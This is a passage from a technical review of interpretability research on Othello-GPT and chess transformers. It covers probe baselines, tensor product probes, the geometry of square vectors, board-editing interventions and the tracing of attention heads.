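U = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)
```

A value of 0 means the probe does no better than the summary, and 1 means it recovers everything the summary leaves out.

Garg took eight positions from each of 1,000 random games and built three summaries, each adding to the one before:

| What the decoder receives about a square | Floor, black/white | Floor, mine/theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Its location and the move number | 0.62 | 0.62 |
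| Also whether one of the last four moves filled it, and whose | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Also whether anyone ever played there, who, and how long ago | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The richest summary describes the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. It gives the right owner for about 64% of the discs and also shows which squares are empty, so its accuracy over all squares is about 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.64, or 0.81. Accuracy above this baseline reflects information about flips.

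The linear black/white probe, at 0.745, falls below the floor (U = −0.30). Decision trees set that floor, but a linear decoder working from the same summary also outperforms the probe, at 0.76. The 75% accuracy that several groups have measured is therefore no evidence that the network computes flips. The nonlinear black/white probe, at 0.89, closes 45% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy, and the linear mine/theirs probe closes 92%.

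These percentages depend on what the summary contains. Garg notes that a summary that approximated flips with rough rules would raise the floor and lower every score above it. This matters most for accuracies in the low nineties. Measured against a floor of 81%, the 90.8% accuracy that Hazineh and colleagues found after one layer recovers only about half of the effect of flips. In later layers, errors become so rare that approximate rules would have to be very accurate to produce so few.

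Cao and colleagues provide a comparison that needs no baseline. They collected 1,000 positions in which the next move flips exactly one disc, and paired that move with another legal move by the same player that leaves the disc alone. The two move lists differ only in the last token, and neither last move places a disc on that disc's square. On that square, the probe's score for "mine" minus its score for "theirs" differs between the two lists by 14 logits on average (a logit is a score before softmax turns it into a probability), with a 95% confidence interval of 13.86 to 14.10. A record of who placed each disc would give the same reading in both cases, so the probe is reading a quantity that changes when a disc is flipped.

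### The same labels in chess

Chess can test whether ownership labels suit only Othello. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) studies transformers trained to predict the next character in records of human games. Linear probes classified each square as one of 13 states: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. The best probe was right on 99.1% of squares for an eight-layer network and 99.6% for a sixteen-layer one, compared with about 75% for untrained networks.

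Karvonen adopted the labels "mine" and "yours" from the Othello work but trained separate groups of probes for White's moves and for Black's, so "mine" always means the same colour within each group. The high accuracies show that the chessboard is linearly readable when the side to move is fixed, but not whether one set of directions works for both players, which is where the labels made a difference in Othello.

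Sparse autoencoders, which are trained without board labels, give more direct evidence. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained hundreds of them on a chess network and on Othello-GPT. The directions they could interpret typically tracked properties relative to the player to move, such as "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". To avoid this complication, they measured activations only just before White's moves, when the two descriptions coincide. Their scores therefore cannot show how consistently the directions follow the player instead of the colour.

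The finding is still of some interest because chess is less symmetrical than Othello. In Othello, if every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same. In chess, White's pawns advance up the board and Black's advance down it, so exchanging the colours also requires turning the board around. A network therefore gains less by using one set of patterns for both players. Relative features appear anyway, which suggests that they are not peculiar to Othello's rules. The stronger test is to compare both sets of labels across all moves, as was done to settle the question for Othello.

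### Legal moves are readable too

If what can be read from a network's activations were enough to identify what it represents, the set of legal moves would qualify too, because the output layer is itself a linear probe for legal moves. Garg found that the top-scoring move was legal in 58,958 of 58,992 positions.

Nanda trained a probe on the residual stream after layer 6 and noticed that its direction for "this square is empty" partly coincided with the direction the output layer uses to score the same square as a next move. A square with a high score is almost certainly empty, so a probe trained to find empty squares can get some of its accuracy from information about legality. More generally, the direction a probe finds may mix the quantity it was trained to predict with others that correlate with it in the games.

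Cao and colleagues also trained linear probes to classify whether the move just played was legal, whereas the output layer concerns the moves available next. For each example, they kept the earlier moves of a game fixed and used either the real last move or a substitute that was illegal in one of three ways: it placed a disc on an occupied square, flanked nothing for either player, or was legal only for the opponent.

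The probe receives the vector at this last move, after layer 5. On games not used in training, a probe with the two labels legal and illegal was right 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe that also had to identify the broken rule was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. As a check, the researchers had the probe compare pairs of legal moves from the same game, and it ranked them no better than chance.

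To detect a move that flanks nothing, the vector must contain information about the position before the move. This could be the earlier board or the scores for legal moves that the network had begun to compute one step earlier, since attention heads can carry these forward. The probe's success does not show which. A move to an occupied square can be detected from the move list alone, yet the probe recognised this kind of violation least well. The training games contained no illegal moves, so training did not reward the network for marking a repeated square as an error.

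Cao and colleagues found a trace of illegal moves without using labels too. They measured how far the vector travels from one move to the next and compared this with the usual distance at the same stage of legal games. The distance tends to be shorter after an illegal move. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, this measure ranks the illegal move as more suspicious 68% of the time, or 76% when the violation is a failure to flank. This may be because an illegal move flips no discs, so an internal board has less to update, but the researchers present only a correlation. The distributions also overlap heavily. At the threshold they chose, 37% of the legal comparison moves counted as violations.

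Nanda and colleagues also trained a linear probe to identify the discs that the latest move had flipped. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed discs and false alarms, reached 97%. Weighted sums of the same vectors can recover disc ownership, flips, legal next moves and the legality of the last move.

### What readability can decide between the candidates

A linear probe with one set of weights can read ownership on both players' turns, but it cannot read colour this way. The absolute and relative boards contain the same information until someone passes, so this result shows how the network encodes a position but not whether the code is about colours or owners. Nanda and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a network that calculates gravity. Newton's law uses the square of the distance between two objects, so a neuron might carry the squared distance, which could be called a nonlinear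 representation of distance or a linear representation of its square. They suggest that what counts as a natural feature may lie "in the eye of the beholder".

The probe results also make it very unlikely that Othello-GPT finds legal moves without computing most of the board in an accessible form. Karvonen argues that a chess board is not a linear function of the moves, so an accurate linear probe shows that the network has transformed the moves into something closer to the board. The same holds for Othello, where most of the difficulty comes from flips. Different boards can also have identical legal moves, so a probe could not identify disc owners with 97% accuracy from a representation of legal moves alone. The board may still be only an intermediate step or a by-product.

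Nanda and colleagues found that board probes become less accurate towards the end of the game, a drop hidden by averages over whole games. Future-equivalence predicts that a network could lose track of some discs at this stage without predicting moves less accurately, because no later move depends on those discs. But late positions also follow longer chains of flips, which are harder to compute. The researchers do not decide between these explanations. Telling them apart would require scoring the discs that still affect later moves separately from those that do not.

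Even when a probe reads the board accurately, the network may not use that information to predict moves. The smallest network that Hazineh and colleagues trained illustrates this. It has one layer with one attention head and predicts legal moves about 95% of the time. They found that linear probes read the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of deeper ones, but changing that board did not change the predicted moves accordingly. This is to be expected, because only the output layer follows a network's single layer, and a weighted sum cannot determine whether a line of opposing discs ends in one of the player's own. The network therefore cannot work out legal moves from a board that first becomes readable after that single layer.

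## Checking whether the internal geometry matches the layout of the board

The linear probes for the relative board have 192 directions, three for each square. Their training doesn't depend on which squares are next to each other. Shuffling the squares' names, so that "c4" meant h7 and "c5" meant a2, would leave the probes just as accurate. Their accuracy therefore shows that the network encodes each square's state, but not that it arranges the squares in any way.

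*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) defines a structural correspondence as a pairing of internal states with outside things that preserves a pattern of relations. The internal relations can differ in kind from the external ones. For example, c4 touches c5 on the board, and the matching relation inside the network could be a small angle between the directions for the two squares.

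A network can represent every square correctly even if its internal geometry does not match the layout of the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* compares this to an ordinary program, which may store neighbouring squares at unrelated memory addresses and find neighbours by arithmetic on coordinates. Othello-GPT's directions for the squares could likewise be arranged at random, with the neighbour relations encoded in the weights that use those directions. So the lack of a board-like geometry would not be evidence against a board representation, though finding such a geometry would be extra evidence for one, provided that it comes from the network and not from the probe or the games.

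### Early pictures of the probe directions

Li and colleagues plotted the weights of their black/white probes using principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the few dimensions along which a set of vectors varies most. When they joined the points for neighbouring squares, a distorted grid appeared. Probes on an untrained network also produced a grid, though a more jumbled one. Li and colleagues suggest that the shape may reflect correlations between the contents of neighbouring squares. Such correlations can give the probes for those squares similar weights even when the network has no map of the board.

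*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* repeats the analysis with linear mine/theirs probes at layer 7. In two dimensions, the board's rows and columns form roughly straight lines, making a clearer grid than in 2022. The paper cautions that some of the pattern might come from probing itself, since the untrained network also produced a grid.

### A probe built from squares and labels

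Lee and colleagues replaced the 192 separate directions with parts that the squares share. The idea comes from tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 as a way to store structured information in a vector. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, explain it with the sequence 2, 1, 7. Adding one vector for each number loses the order. Using a separate vector for every combination of number and place keeps it, but then "2 in first place" and "2 in second place" have nothing in common. A tensor product representation has one vector per place and one per number, and multiplies each number's vector by the vector for its place. In Othello, the places are squares and the contents are mine, theirs and empty.

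The version of the probe that Lee and colleagues analyse most closely has three sets of weights:

- a vector r_s of 52 numbers for each of the 64 squares
- a vector f_c of two numbers for each of the three labels
- a linear map M, which turns the residual stream vector h into a table B with 52 rows and two columns, called the binding matrix

The square and label vectors are the same for every position, and only B changes. The probe gives each combination of square s and label c the score

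```
B = M(h)
score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c
```

Multiplying B by a square's vector gives two numbers for that square. The probe compares these numbers with each label vector and outputs the label with the highest score.

An idealised case shows why this can work. After Black's opening move to c4, the disc there is "theirs" for White and the disc on e5 is "mine". Suppose B were a sum with one term per square:

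```
B = r_c4 f_theirsᵀ + r_e5 f_mineᵀ + ...
```

If all the square vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other, multiplying by r_c4 removes every term except the one for c4 and leaves f_theirs. But a 52-dimensional space has room for only 52 perpendicular vectors, so some of the 64 square vectors must overlap. Any board-like geometry would show up in which pairs of vectors overlap.

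Lee and colleagues found that the probe needs at least two numbers per label. With only one, each label's score would be its number times some value x for the square. The label with the largest number would score highest whenever x is positive, and the label with the smallest whenever x is negative, so the label in between could never score highest. Two numbers are always enough, because adding the same amount to all three scores does not change the probabilities.

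PCA of the three label vectors gives one axis that separates empty from occupied squares and another that separates the player's own discs from the opponent's. These axes are weak evidence about the network because they depend partly on which of many equivalent solutions training reached. The three label vectors form a triangle, and one can stretch, skew or shift it into any other triangle without changing any predictions, if M is adjusted to compensate.

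### How much the shared parts explain

After layer 7, the tensor product probe is about 99% accurate, like the linear probe, but has 56,582 weights instead of 98,304. Lee and colleagues also built a version that replaces the square vectors with eight row vectors and eight column vectors. When each of these vectors has eight numbers, the probe has 65,670 weights and is also nearly perfectly accurate.

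Most of this saving comes from redundancy in the probe and has nothing to do with the board. Only differences between the three scores matter, so a linear probe needs just two directions per square, or 65,536 weights. The row-and-column version uses slightly more than that. The version with 52 numbers per square uses about 14% less, and only this further reduction depends on squares sharing structure.

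Lee and colleagues tested whether any compression would do as well as the tensor product probe. They approximated the linear probe's 192 directions by combinations of *k* shared directions, using truncated singular value decomposition, a standard method for keeping such an approximation close to the original. Accuracy was only 85% with *k* = 80, which takes about as many weights as the tensor product probe, and reached 99% at *k* = 120. They conclude that the tensor product probe captures more than the overlap between directions (their low rank). The comparison is not quite even, because they trained the tensor product probe for accuracy but did not retrain the compressed one. The binding matrix also holds 104 numbers, while the compressed probe of similar size had only 80 shared directions. A linear probe trained from the start with 104 shared directions would be a fairer comparison.

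The linear probes can be recovered from the tensor product probe by multiplying out the score, which gives one fixed direction for every square and label:

```
score(s, c) = w_(s,c) · h,   where w_(s,c) = Mᵀ vec(r_s f_cᵀ)
```

Here vec writes a table out as a single list. With 64 numbers per square, these directions match the separately trained linear probes almost perfectly, and with 56 they are still very similar. The match at 64 is unsurprising because the probe can then give every square its own perpendicular vector and store the linear probes in another form. The formula also means that a tensor product probe is a restricted linear probe, so it cannot read anything an ordinary linear probe could not. Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT itself keeps squares and labels apart or multiplies them, although edits made with the probe change the predicted moves.

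Zhang and McCoy use a more demanding test on other networks. They construct the hidden vector from its supposed parts instead of reading the parts from the vector. In small recurrent networks that copy or reverse six-number sequences, replacing the real vector with the constructed one still gave the right output 99.97% of the time. For simple sentences in three large language models, the constructed vectors accounted for more than 60% of the variance in the real ones. The same test on Othello-GPT would show how much of the residual stream a board can account for and how much is left for other things, such as legal moves.

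### Which squares have similar vectors

Lee and colleagues compared the 52-number square vectors with the layout of the board. For each square, they picked as many of the nearest vectors as the square has neighbours on the board (three in a corner, five on an edge and eight elsewhere). Roughly 60% of these vectors belonged to true neighbours, and most of the others to squares in the same row, column or diagonal. Random picks would be neighbours about 11% of the time.

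They also measured the cosine similarity of all 2,016 pairs of squares, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then calculated how much of the variation in similarity depends on how many rows and columns apart the squares are. Two baselines show how much geometry appears without Othello-GPT:

| What the probe was trained on | Share of variation explained |
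|---|---|
| Othello-GPT's residual stream | 0.54 |
| Boards from real games, with an unrelated random vector for each square and label | 0.24 |
| Boards with a random label on every square | 0.03 |

The lowest figure is what pure noise would give, since the calculation fits 63 averages to 2,016 pairs and 62/2,015 is about 0.03. The form of the probe therefore creates no geometry by itself. The middle row is the case of scattered memory addresses, a code with no map. It still scores 0.24 because the contents of nearby squares are related in real games, which supports the explanation Li and colleagues suggested for their grids. Only the rise from 0.24 to 0.54 needs to be explained by Othello-GPT itself.

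The geometry also depends on the size of the probe. In the row-and-column version with eight numbers per row, the row vectors are almost perpendicular, so row 1 is no more similar to row 2 than to row 8. That probe reads the board about equally well but contains no map of the rows. As Lee and colleagues note, one can transform the square vectors and compensate in M, just as with the labels. Neighbouring squares get similar vectors only when the probe has too few dimensions to keep all the vectors nearly perpendicular. The evidence for a map is therefore the difference from the baselines, not the similarity of neighbouring squares in any one probe.

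### Comparing one network with another

A geometry that different networks share is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs, among them GPT-2 and Mistral, to predict Othello moves, using championship games and random legal games. To compare two models, they took vectors from the last decoder layer of each and learned a mapping from one model's vectors to the other's. They did this both with matched pairs of vectors (supervised) and without them (unsupervised). After mapping, the cosine similarities ranged from 69% to 97%.

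These scores are hard to interpret because Yuan and Søgaard report no baseline from untrained networks or shuffled vectors. Such a baseline can be high. *MetaOthello* compares the probe directions for two games after finding the rotation that best aligns them. Even shuffled directions have an average similarity of about 0.68 after rotation, because a rotation in 512 dimensions has so many adjustable parameters. That figure does not carry over directly to other vectors and mappings, but it is a reason not to read 69% as strong agreement. The models that Yuan and Søgaard aligned were also trained on only 20,000 games, a thousandth of Othello-GPT's training set.

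Perfect alignment between two models would show that they share a geometry, but that geometry might not match the layout of the board. Two networks that scattered the squares in the same way would also align perfectly. Any two networks that predict well must also agree on the legal moves by the last layer, so we should expect some alignment there even if neither network represents the board.

Yuan and Søgaard also have more direct evidence, because they found that the vectors for nearby squares tend to be close together. They illustrate this with single positions, which is less informative than averaging over all pairs of squares and comparing the result with baselines.

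### Ownership, layout or legality

The tensor product probe cannot show whether the model represents colours or ownership, because Lee and colleagues trained it on Nanda and colleagues' relative labels. Any accurate probe trained on those labels will have an axis between own and opposing discs. With black and white labels, the tensor product probe could be no more accurate than an ordinary linear probe, which stays near 75%.

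The square vectors can't show whether the network uses absolute or relative labels, because both versions of the board have the same rows and columns. The case for relative labels therefore still depends on comparing the two sets of labels directly. Garg adds another comparison to those in the previous section, using a linear probe that received a record of who placed each disc. Giving the probe the network's activations as well left its accuracy almost unchanged with black and white labels (0.768 before, 0.767 after), but raised it from 0.808 to 0.989 with mine and theirs.

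Legality is a more serious alternative explanation of the geometry. Othello-GPT can learn the board's layout only from which moves are legal after which others, and legality depends on flanking discs along lines of neighbouring squares. Williams warns that a system may match one structure only because that structure resembles another, which explains the system's behaviour more directly. Here, the vectors might match the board's layout only because legal moves follow the same lines.

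Legal moves often fall on neighbouring squares. After c4 and e3, for example, Black's five moves form an unbroken column from f2 to f6. A probe with limited capacity could therefore give neighbouring squares similar vectors even if the network encoded only legal moves. The residual stream probably contains much of this information after layer 7, one layer before the end. The random-vector baseline contains only the board, so it cannot show whether the rise from 0.24 to 0.54 comes from the way the network stores discs or from legal moves mixed into the same vectors. A code for legal moves alone could not produce the accuracy of the linear probes, so the doubt is only about whether the geometry adds to that evidence.

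One control would be to add a random vector for each legal move to the baseline and retrain the probe. If the score rose from 0.24 to about 0.54, legal moves would be enough to explain the extra geometry. If it barely changed, that explanation would be much less plausible.

Another control is to change the rule for legal moves. *MetaOthello* includes a game called DelFlank, in which a move needs only a neighbouring disc of the player's own colour, and flanked discs disappear instead of flipping. In a network trained on both games, the probe directions for DelFlank and ordinary Othello have a similarity of about 0.67, which rises above 0.90 in most layers after rotation. The directions are therefore arranged similarly despite a large change in what makes a move legal, which is some evidence that flanking legality is not the source of the arrangement. But the same network learned both games,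 so it may have reused one code to save space. DelFlank's legal moves also depend on neighbouring squares, and its discs still disappear along lines.

A sharper version of this test would apply the legality rule on the normal board and the flipping rule on a scrambled one. Square vectors that followed the scrambled layout would be evidence that the geometry comes from tracking discs. Vectors that followed the normal layout would be harder to interpret, because that layout would also be useful to a network that works out legal moves from a board.

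## Editing the internal board and checking which moves follow

Interventions test whether Othello-GPT uses the board that probes read from its residual stream. If it does, changing one disc on that board should lead the model to predict moves that are legal in the edited position.

### One edit worked out by the rules

After Black opens with c4, White can play c3, e3 or c5. Suppose an edit changes the disc on d5 from "theirs" to "mine". White is to move, so this turns a black disc white. Asterisks mark White's legal moves:

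```
before the edit        after the edit
   a b c d e f            a b c d e f
2  . . . . . .         2  . . . . . .
3  . . * . * .         3  . * * * * *
4  . . B B B .         4  . . B B B .
5  . . * B W .         5  . . . W W .
6  . . . . . .         6  . . . . . .
```

White can no longer play c5, because the adjacent disc on d5 is no longer an opposing one. Three moves become legal, because the white disc on d5 can now serve as the far end of a flanked line: b3 flanks c4, d3 flanks d4, and f3 flanks e4. c3 and e3 stay legal because they depend on the white disc on e5.

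The edited board cannot occur in a real game because any first move leaves four black discs and one white disc, but this board has three black and two white.

### Three ways to change the vector

Li and colleagues edited the vector at the latest move with the help of their nonlinear probe for black, white and empty. They measured the mismatch 𝓛 between the probe's output and the board they wanted, and repeatedly moved the vector in the direction that reduces it fastest:

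```
x ← x − α ∂𝓛/∂x
```

They then ran the next layer on the changed vector, edited the result in the same way, and continued to the last layer.

Nanda was wary of this method because gradient descent is powerful enough to push a network far from its normal operation. He tried a simpler edit after layer 4, reversing the sign of the vector's component along one square's mine/theirs direction and changing nothing else. This worked in the examples he examined, though imperfectly and with some tuning. Nanda and colleagues then tested the idea systematically by adding a square's "mine", "theirs" or "empty" direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the vector at each layer.

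The tensor product probe of Lee and colleagues stores the board in a binding matrix B, so they edited B. To change square s from an old label to a new one, they replaced one term of the matrix and translated the difference back into the residual stream:

```
ΔB = r_s (f_new − f_old)ᵀ
z  = M⁺ vec(ΔB)
h′ = h + α z/‖z‖
```

M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, the map from the residual stream to B. It gives the smallest change in the stream that has the wanted effect on B. Editing square s still changes the scores of any other square t whose vector overlaps with that of s, in proportion to r_t · r_s.

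### How often the right moves follow

Each case in the benchmark of Li and colleagues consists of a partial game, a square and a new state for that square. If N moves are legal on the edited board, the benchmark compares them with the network's N highest-scoring moves and counts the illegal moves on the network's list plus the legal moves missing from it. Both lists have N entries, so each illegal move displaces a legal one and adds two to the count. For example, if the network's list after the d5 edit were correct except that it still included c5 instead of f3, the count would be two.

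Li and colleagues tested edits in 1,000 cases with boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 with boards that it cannot. On average, the edits changed the set of legal moves by 2.12 squares. Without an edit, the network's predictions had 2.68 errors per case on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. Editing reduced these to 0.12 and 0.06. Errors come in pairs, so at most 30 of the 1,000 unreachable boards produced any error after editing. Memorised positions cannot explain this result, because the unreachable boards never occurred in training.

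Nanda and colleagues used the same scoring on 1,000 cases and also tried erasing discs:

| Edit | No edit | Gradient descent with the nonlinear probe | Adding one linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Adding one fixed direction therefore works at least as well as the more elaborate procedure. An error of 0.10 means at least 95% of the cases had no errors, and 0.02 means at least 99% had none.

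This scoring depends only on the order of the predictions, so a newly legal move can count as correct even if its probability is well below that of the others. According to Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, this happened in Nanda's first examples. Li and colleagues also compared the predicted probabilities with a uniform distribution over the legal moves and found a similar improvement.

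Lee and colleagues instead counted every move with a probability above 1% as predicted. On 1,000 test positions, both linear and tensor product edits brought the errors close to zero, even when they changed several squares at once. For each position, the researchers tried ten strengths for each edit, in every combination. If they reported results from the best combination, as their description suggests, the results show that a suitable edit exists, but not that one fixed strength would work as well everywhere.

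Flipping and erasing also change the predictions as expected in the networks trained for *MetaOthello*, including those for altered rules. Linear edits work in chess too. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, measured how much probability a chess network assigned to legal moves after an edit. They report a success rate of 88% for linear probes and 41% for edits based on sparse autoencoders. They label each piece by colour, so the preference for ownership labels in Othello may not carry over to chess.

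### Where in the network edits work

Li and colleagues got their best results by editing layer 4 and every layer after it. Starting earlier changes layers where the board representation is not yet reliable. Editing only the deepest layers changes what the probe reads, but leaves too little computation for the edit to change the predicted moves. In one example, they flipped a disc in the representation at layer 5, and the next layer restored it. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the disc stayed flipped.

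In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) attribute this to the edit changing only the vector at the latest move. The vectors at earlier moves stay unchanged, and attention heads can bring back information about the true board from them. Nanda and colleagues, who also had to edit several layers, suggest that later layers may use information that earlier layers left in the stream, or that the network may correct for the disturbance.

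Editing a single layer can still work if the layer is at the right depth. Hazineh and colleagues took a game with two possible last moves and edited the network's internal vector after one move to match the board after the other. They measured how closely the network's scores resembled those it gives after the other move, averaging over 50 games. The edit worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers, although linear probes decoded the board there almost perfectly. A network with four layers and one attention head per layer gave similar results to the full-sized one.

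Baldwin replaced the entire vector. He built the new one from a target board by inverting the linear probe, using boards from other games. In roughly 28,000 trials, the network gave illegal moves the least probability when he replaced the vector after layer 4 or 5. When he replaced it at earlier layers, the board mostly reverted to the true one. At later layers, the new vector lacked information that the network needed to work out legal moves.

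Hazineh and colleagues suggest that late in the game the network may rely on "surface statistics" instead of the board. The results of Nanda and colleagues are evidence against a complete switch. On 1,000 positions after move 30, their edits reduced the errors from 1.988 to 0.112. They edited more than one layer, which may explain why their late edits succeeded where single-layer edits did not. The network may also have other ways to find late moves while still using the board.

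### Owners or colours

A successful edit does not by itself favour ownership labels, since Li and colleagues succeeded with a probe for black and white. Their procedure, however, recalculates the direction of the edit for each vector. Suppose the probe computes a disc's colour as b_s = p × r_s, the side to move times the owner, as Nanda conjectured. Then

```
∂b_s/∂r_s = p
```

and p is +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. Making a disc blacker therefore means pushing it towards "mine" on Black's turns and towards "theirs" on White's. An instruction about colour can thus become two opposite edits to ownership.

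The edit adds the same direction whichever player is to move, so adding "d5 is mine" has to make the disc act as white when White is to move and as black when Black is to move. The average error could not be as low as 0.10 if this worked for only one player, assuming that the benchmark contains many positions for each. The layers after the edit therefore use a code relative to the player to move.

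The edits also show that "mine" refers to the player about to move. Pushing d5 towards "mine" after Black's c4 changes the predicted moves. If "mine" referred to the player who had just moved, the edit would leave d5 black and the predictions would not change.

Baldwin also edited the network's representation of whose turn it is. His network, unlike Othello-GPT, has a separate token for passes, and a linear probe can identify the side to move from the network's activations with over 99% accuracy. In one example, he switched the turn from White to Black after layer 1. The board decoded by the probes did not change immediately, but the middle layers rebuilt it with most of the owners reversed. The network then gave high probability to Black's legal moves and to two illegal ones. This suggests that the network works out who owns each disc based on whose turn it is, then uses ownership to predict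 moves.

These experiments support the view that the later layers use the relative board format. They don't show that this format represents owners rather than colours, because changing a disc's owner while the turn stays the same also changes its colour.

### A board or a list of legal moves

A rival explanation is that the direction for "d5 is mine" only adjusts the scores of certain moves. After c4, it would raise b3, d3 and f3 and lower c5. But the same edit should have a different effect if Black opens with d3 instead, even though White's legal moves are the same at the start:

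| Opening | White's legal moves before the edit | After d5 becomes "mine" |
|---|---|---|
| c4 | c3, c5, e3 | b3, c3, d3, e3, f3 |
| d3 | c3, c5, e3 | c3, d2, e3, f3 |

A fixed list of adjustments cannot fit both rows. A rule that uses only White's current legal moves and the edited square cannot either, because these are identical in the two positions. To get both right, the network has to combine the edited disc with the discs around it. The benchmark doesn't single out this pair, but low error rates across the many different surroundings it covers are hard to explain without such a combination.

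To find which squares matter for a single move, Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the network's top move fell. The largest falls came from editing the discs that made the move legal. When a move flanked several discs in one line, only editing the nearest one caused a large fall. This follows from the rules, because a line must start with an opposing disc, and a later disc that changes owner can close the line itself. When a move flanked discs in several lines, no single edit in one line made it illegal, which also fits the rules.

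*MetaOthello* tests a network that learned both ordinary Othello and DelFlank, in which legal moves need not flank anything. Directions from the ordinary Othello probe worked almost as well for editing DelFlank positions as directions from the DelFlank probe. If those directions encoded which moves are legal in ordinary Othello, they should have promoted the wrong moves in DelFlank. More plausibly, they encode discs, and the network then applies the rules of the current game.

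Baldwin's experiment supports the same conclusion, because replacing the whole vector overwrites any list of legal moves stored there. The separation is not perfect, since the probe's directions may contain some information about legal moves. The reverse experiment would change the representation of legality and leave the board representation unchanged. Cao and colleagues found linear directions for legal and illegal moves but left editing along them to future work.

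### An edit that matters only later

The benchmarks use edits that change the current legal moves. Lee and colleagues, for example, reject any target board that leaves the legal moves the same, and any board with discs cut off from the rest. This makes the effect of an edit easy to measure, but it leaves out discs that matter only for later moves. A probe may decode such a disc accurately even if the network never uses that information.

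The selection also leaves out edits that should not change the legal moves. Baldwin gives an example in which the edit was meant only to turn the disc on a1 from white to black. It also turned b2 black in the board that the probe read, and the network wrongly gave b4 a low probability. This output was consistent with the board the probe read, but not with the one Baldwin intended. He could not tell whether the network's representations of the two squares overlap or whether the probe had learned a correlation between them.

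The positions after c4 and d3 allow a test of delayed effects. Start with the move list c4 and edit the vector at that move so that a probe reads the board after d3. This means changing c4 from "theirs" to "empty" and d3 from "empty" to "theirs". White's predicted moves should stay the same. Then add White's reply to the list, keep the edited vector in place, and examine the predictions for Black:

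| White's reply | Black's moves if the edit has no later effect | Black's moves if the edited board carries over |
|---|---|---|
| c3 | c2, d3, e6, f5 | b3, c4, e6, f5 |
| e3 | f2, f3, f4, f5, f6 | f2, f3, f4, f5, f6 |
| c5 | b6, c6, d6, e6, f6 | b6, c6, d6, e6, f6 |

An edit that persists to later predictions should change Black's predicted moves after c3 but not after e3 or c5, which would make it easy to distinguish from general damage to the network. Hazineh and colleagues already swap boards between two possible last moves, but they compare only the predictions made immediately afterwards.

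Othello-GPT recomputes the board at c3 from the whole move list, which still contains c4. Each layer at c3 can read only the previous layer's output from earlier moves. If the edit comes after layer 4, the first four layers at c3 therefore run without it. If it comes before layer 1, it amounts to replacing the token c4 with d3, which would change Black's moves whether or not the network represents a board. Repeating the edit at c3 doesn't help either, because the two boards now have different legal moves and the experiment becomes an ordinary benchmark case.

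The token also shows directly that c4 is occupied, which conflicts with the edit. Using two later positions that have the same occupied squares and legal moves, but differ in who owns one disc, would avoid this conflict. Davis and colleagues report that their chess network's internal state depends on the position, not the moves that led to it, so they consider it feasible to use the same edit at different points in a game. This would make such edits easier to construct, but wouldn't stop a network from recomputing the board at the next move.

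One control for a failed board edit is to run the network on d3, copy its entire vector after a given layer, and substitute it for the vector at c4. If the predictions for Black's move after c3 still don't change, later moves take too little from that layer for the experiment to work, and a failed board edit there is uninformative. If the full copy changes the predictions but the board edit does not, the network is carrying forward something other than the board that the probe reads, such as which move was played. If the board edit alone changes the predicted moves from c2 and d3 to b3 and c4, the network uses its representation of discs that had no bearing on White's legal moves.

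## Tracing how the network computes the board and what it uses it for

Editing the board shows that Othello-GPT's later layers depend on it, but not how the network works it out or which parts use it. Researchers can trace both because every attention head and neuron adds its output to the residual stream. A linear probe's score for a square is a weighted sum of the stream, so it splits into one contribution per component:

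```
w · x = w · (input vector) + sum of w · (each head's output)
                           + sum of w · (each neuron's output)
```

The same directions help on the other side of the board. If a neuron's input weights point along the direction for "d5 is mine", the neuron responds to that statement. Nanda therefore treats the probe as a checkpoint between the circuits that compute the board and the circuits that use it. (Most of this research numbers the eight layers from 0 to 7, so layer 5 is the sixth.)

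### Finding the empty squares

A square is occupied once its token has appeared in the move list, so the network only has to collect the earlier tokens. Nanda and colleagues calculated from the weights alone what a head h in the first layer adds to the stream when it attends to a move m:

```
played_h(m) = E(m) × V_h × O_h
```

E(m) is the vector for the move's token, V_h is the table of weights that extracts information from it, and O_h the table that writes the result into the stream. The researchers compared this output with the probe's direction for "this square is empty". The cosine similarity averaged −0.862 over the 60 playable squares, where −1 means opposite directions. So the heads mark a square as occupied by writing nearly the reverse of "empty". This fits the earlier probe results for empty squares, where accuracy rises from 76.8% before these heads run to 98.9% just after.

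Nanda and colleagues also checked this on 4,569 partial games that included a move to A4. They replaced that move with another that kept the game legal, and measured how each head's output changed along the "A4 is empty" direction. Two first-layer heads responded when one player had filled the square, and three others responded when the other player had.

### Keeping track of owners

Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, found that most heads in the network attend either only to moves an even number of steps back or only to moves an odd number of steps back. The attention patterns of these heads are almost the same in every game and give less weight to distant moves.

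The colour such a head attends to changes every turn. If neither player has passed, a head that attends an even number of steps back will be on White's moves at move 10 and Black's at move 11. Heads that always attended to Black's moves, or always to White's, would be more useful to a network that tracked colours. Nanda and colleagues take the alternation as further evidence that the network computes ownership.

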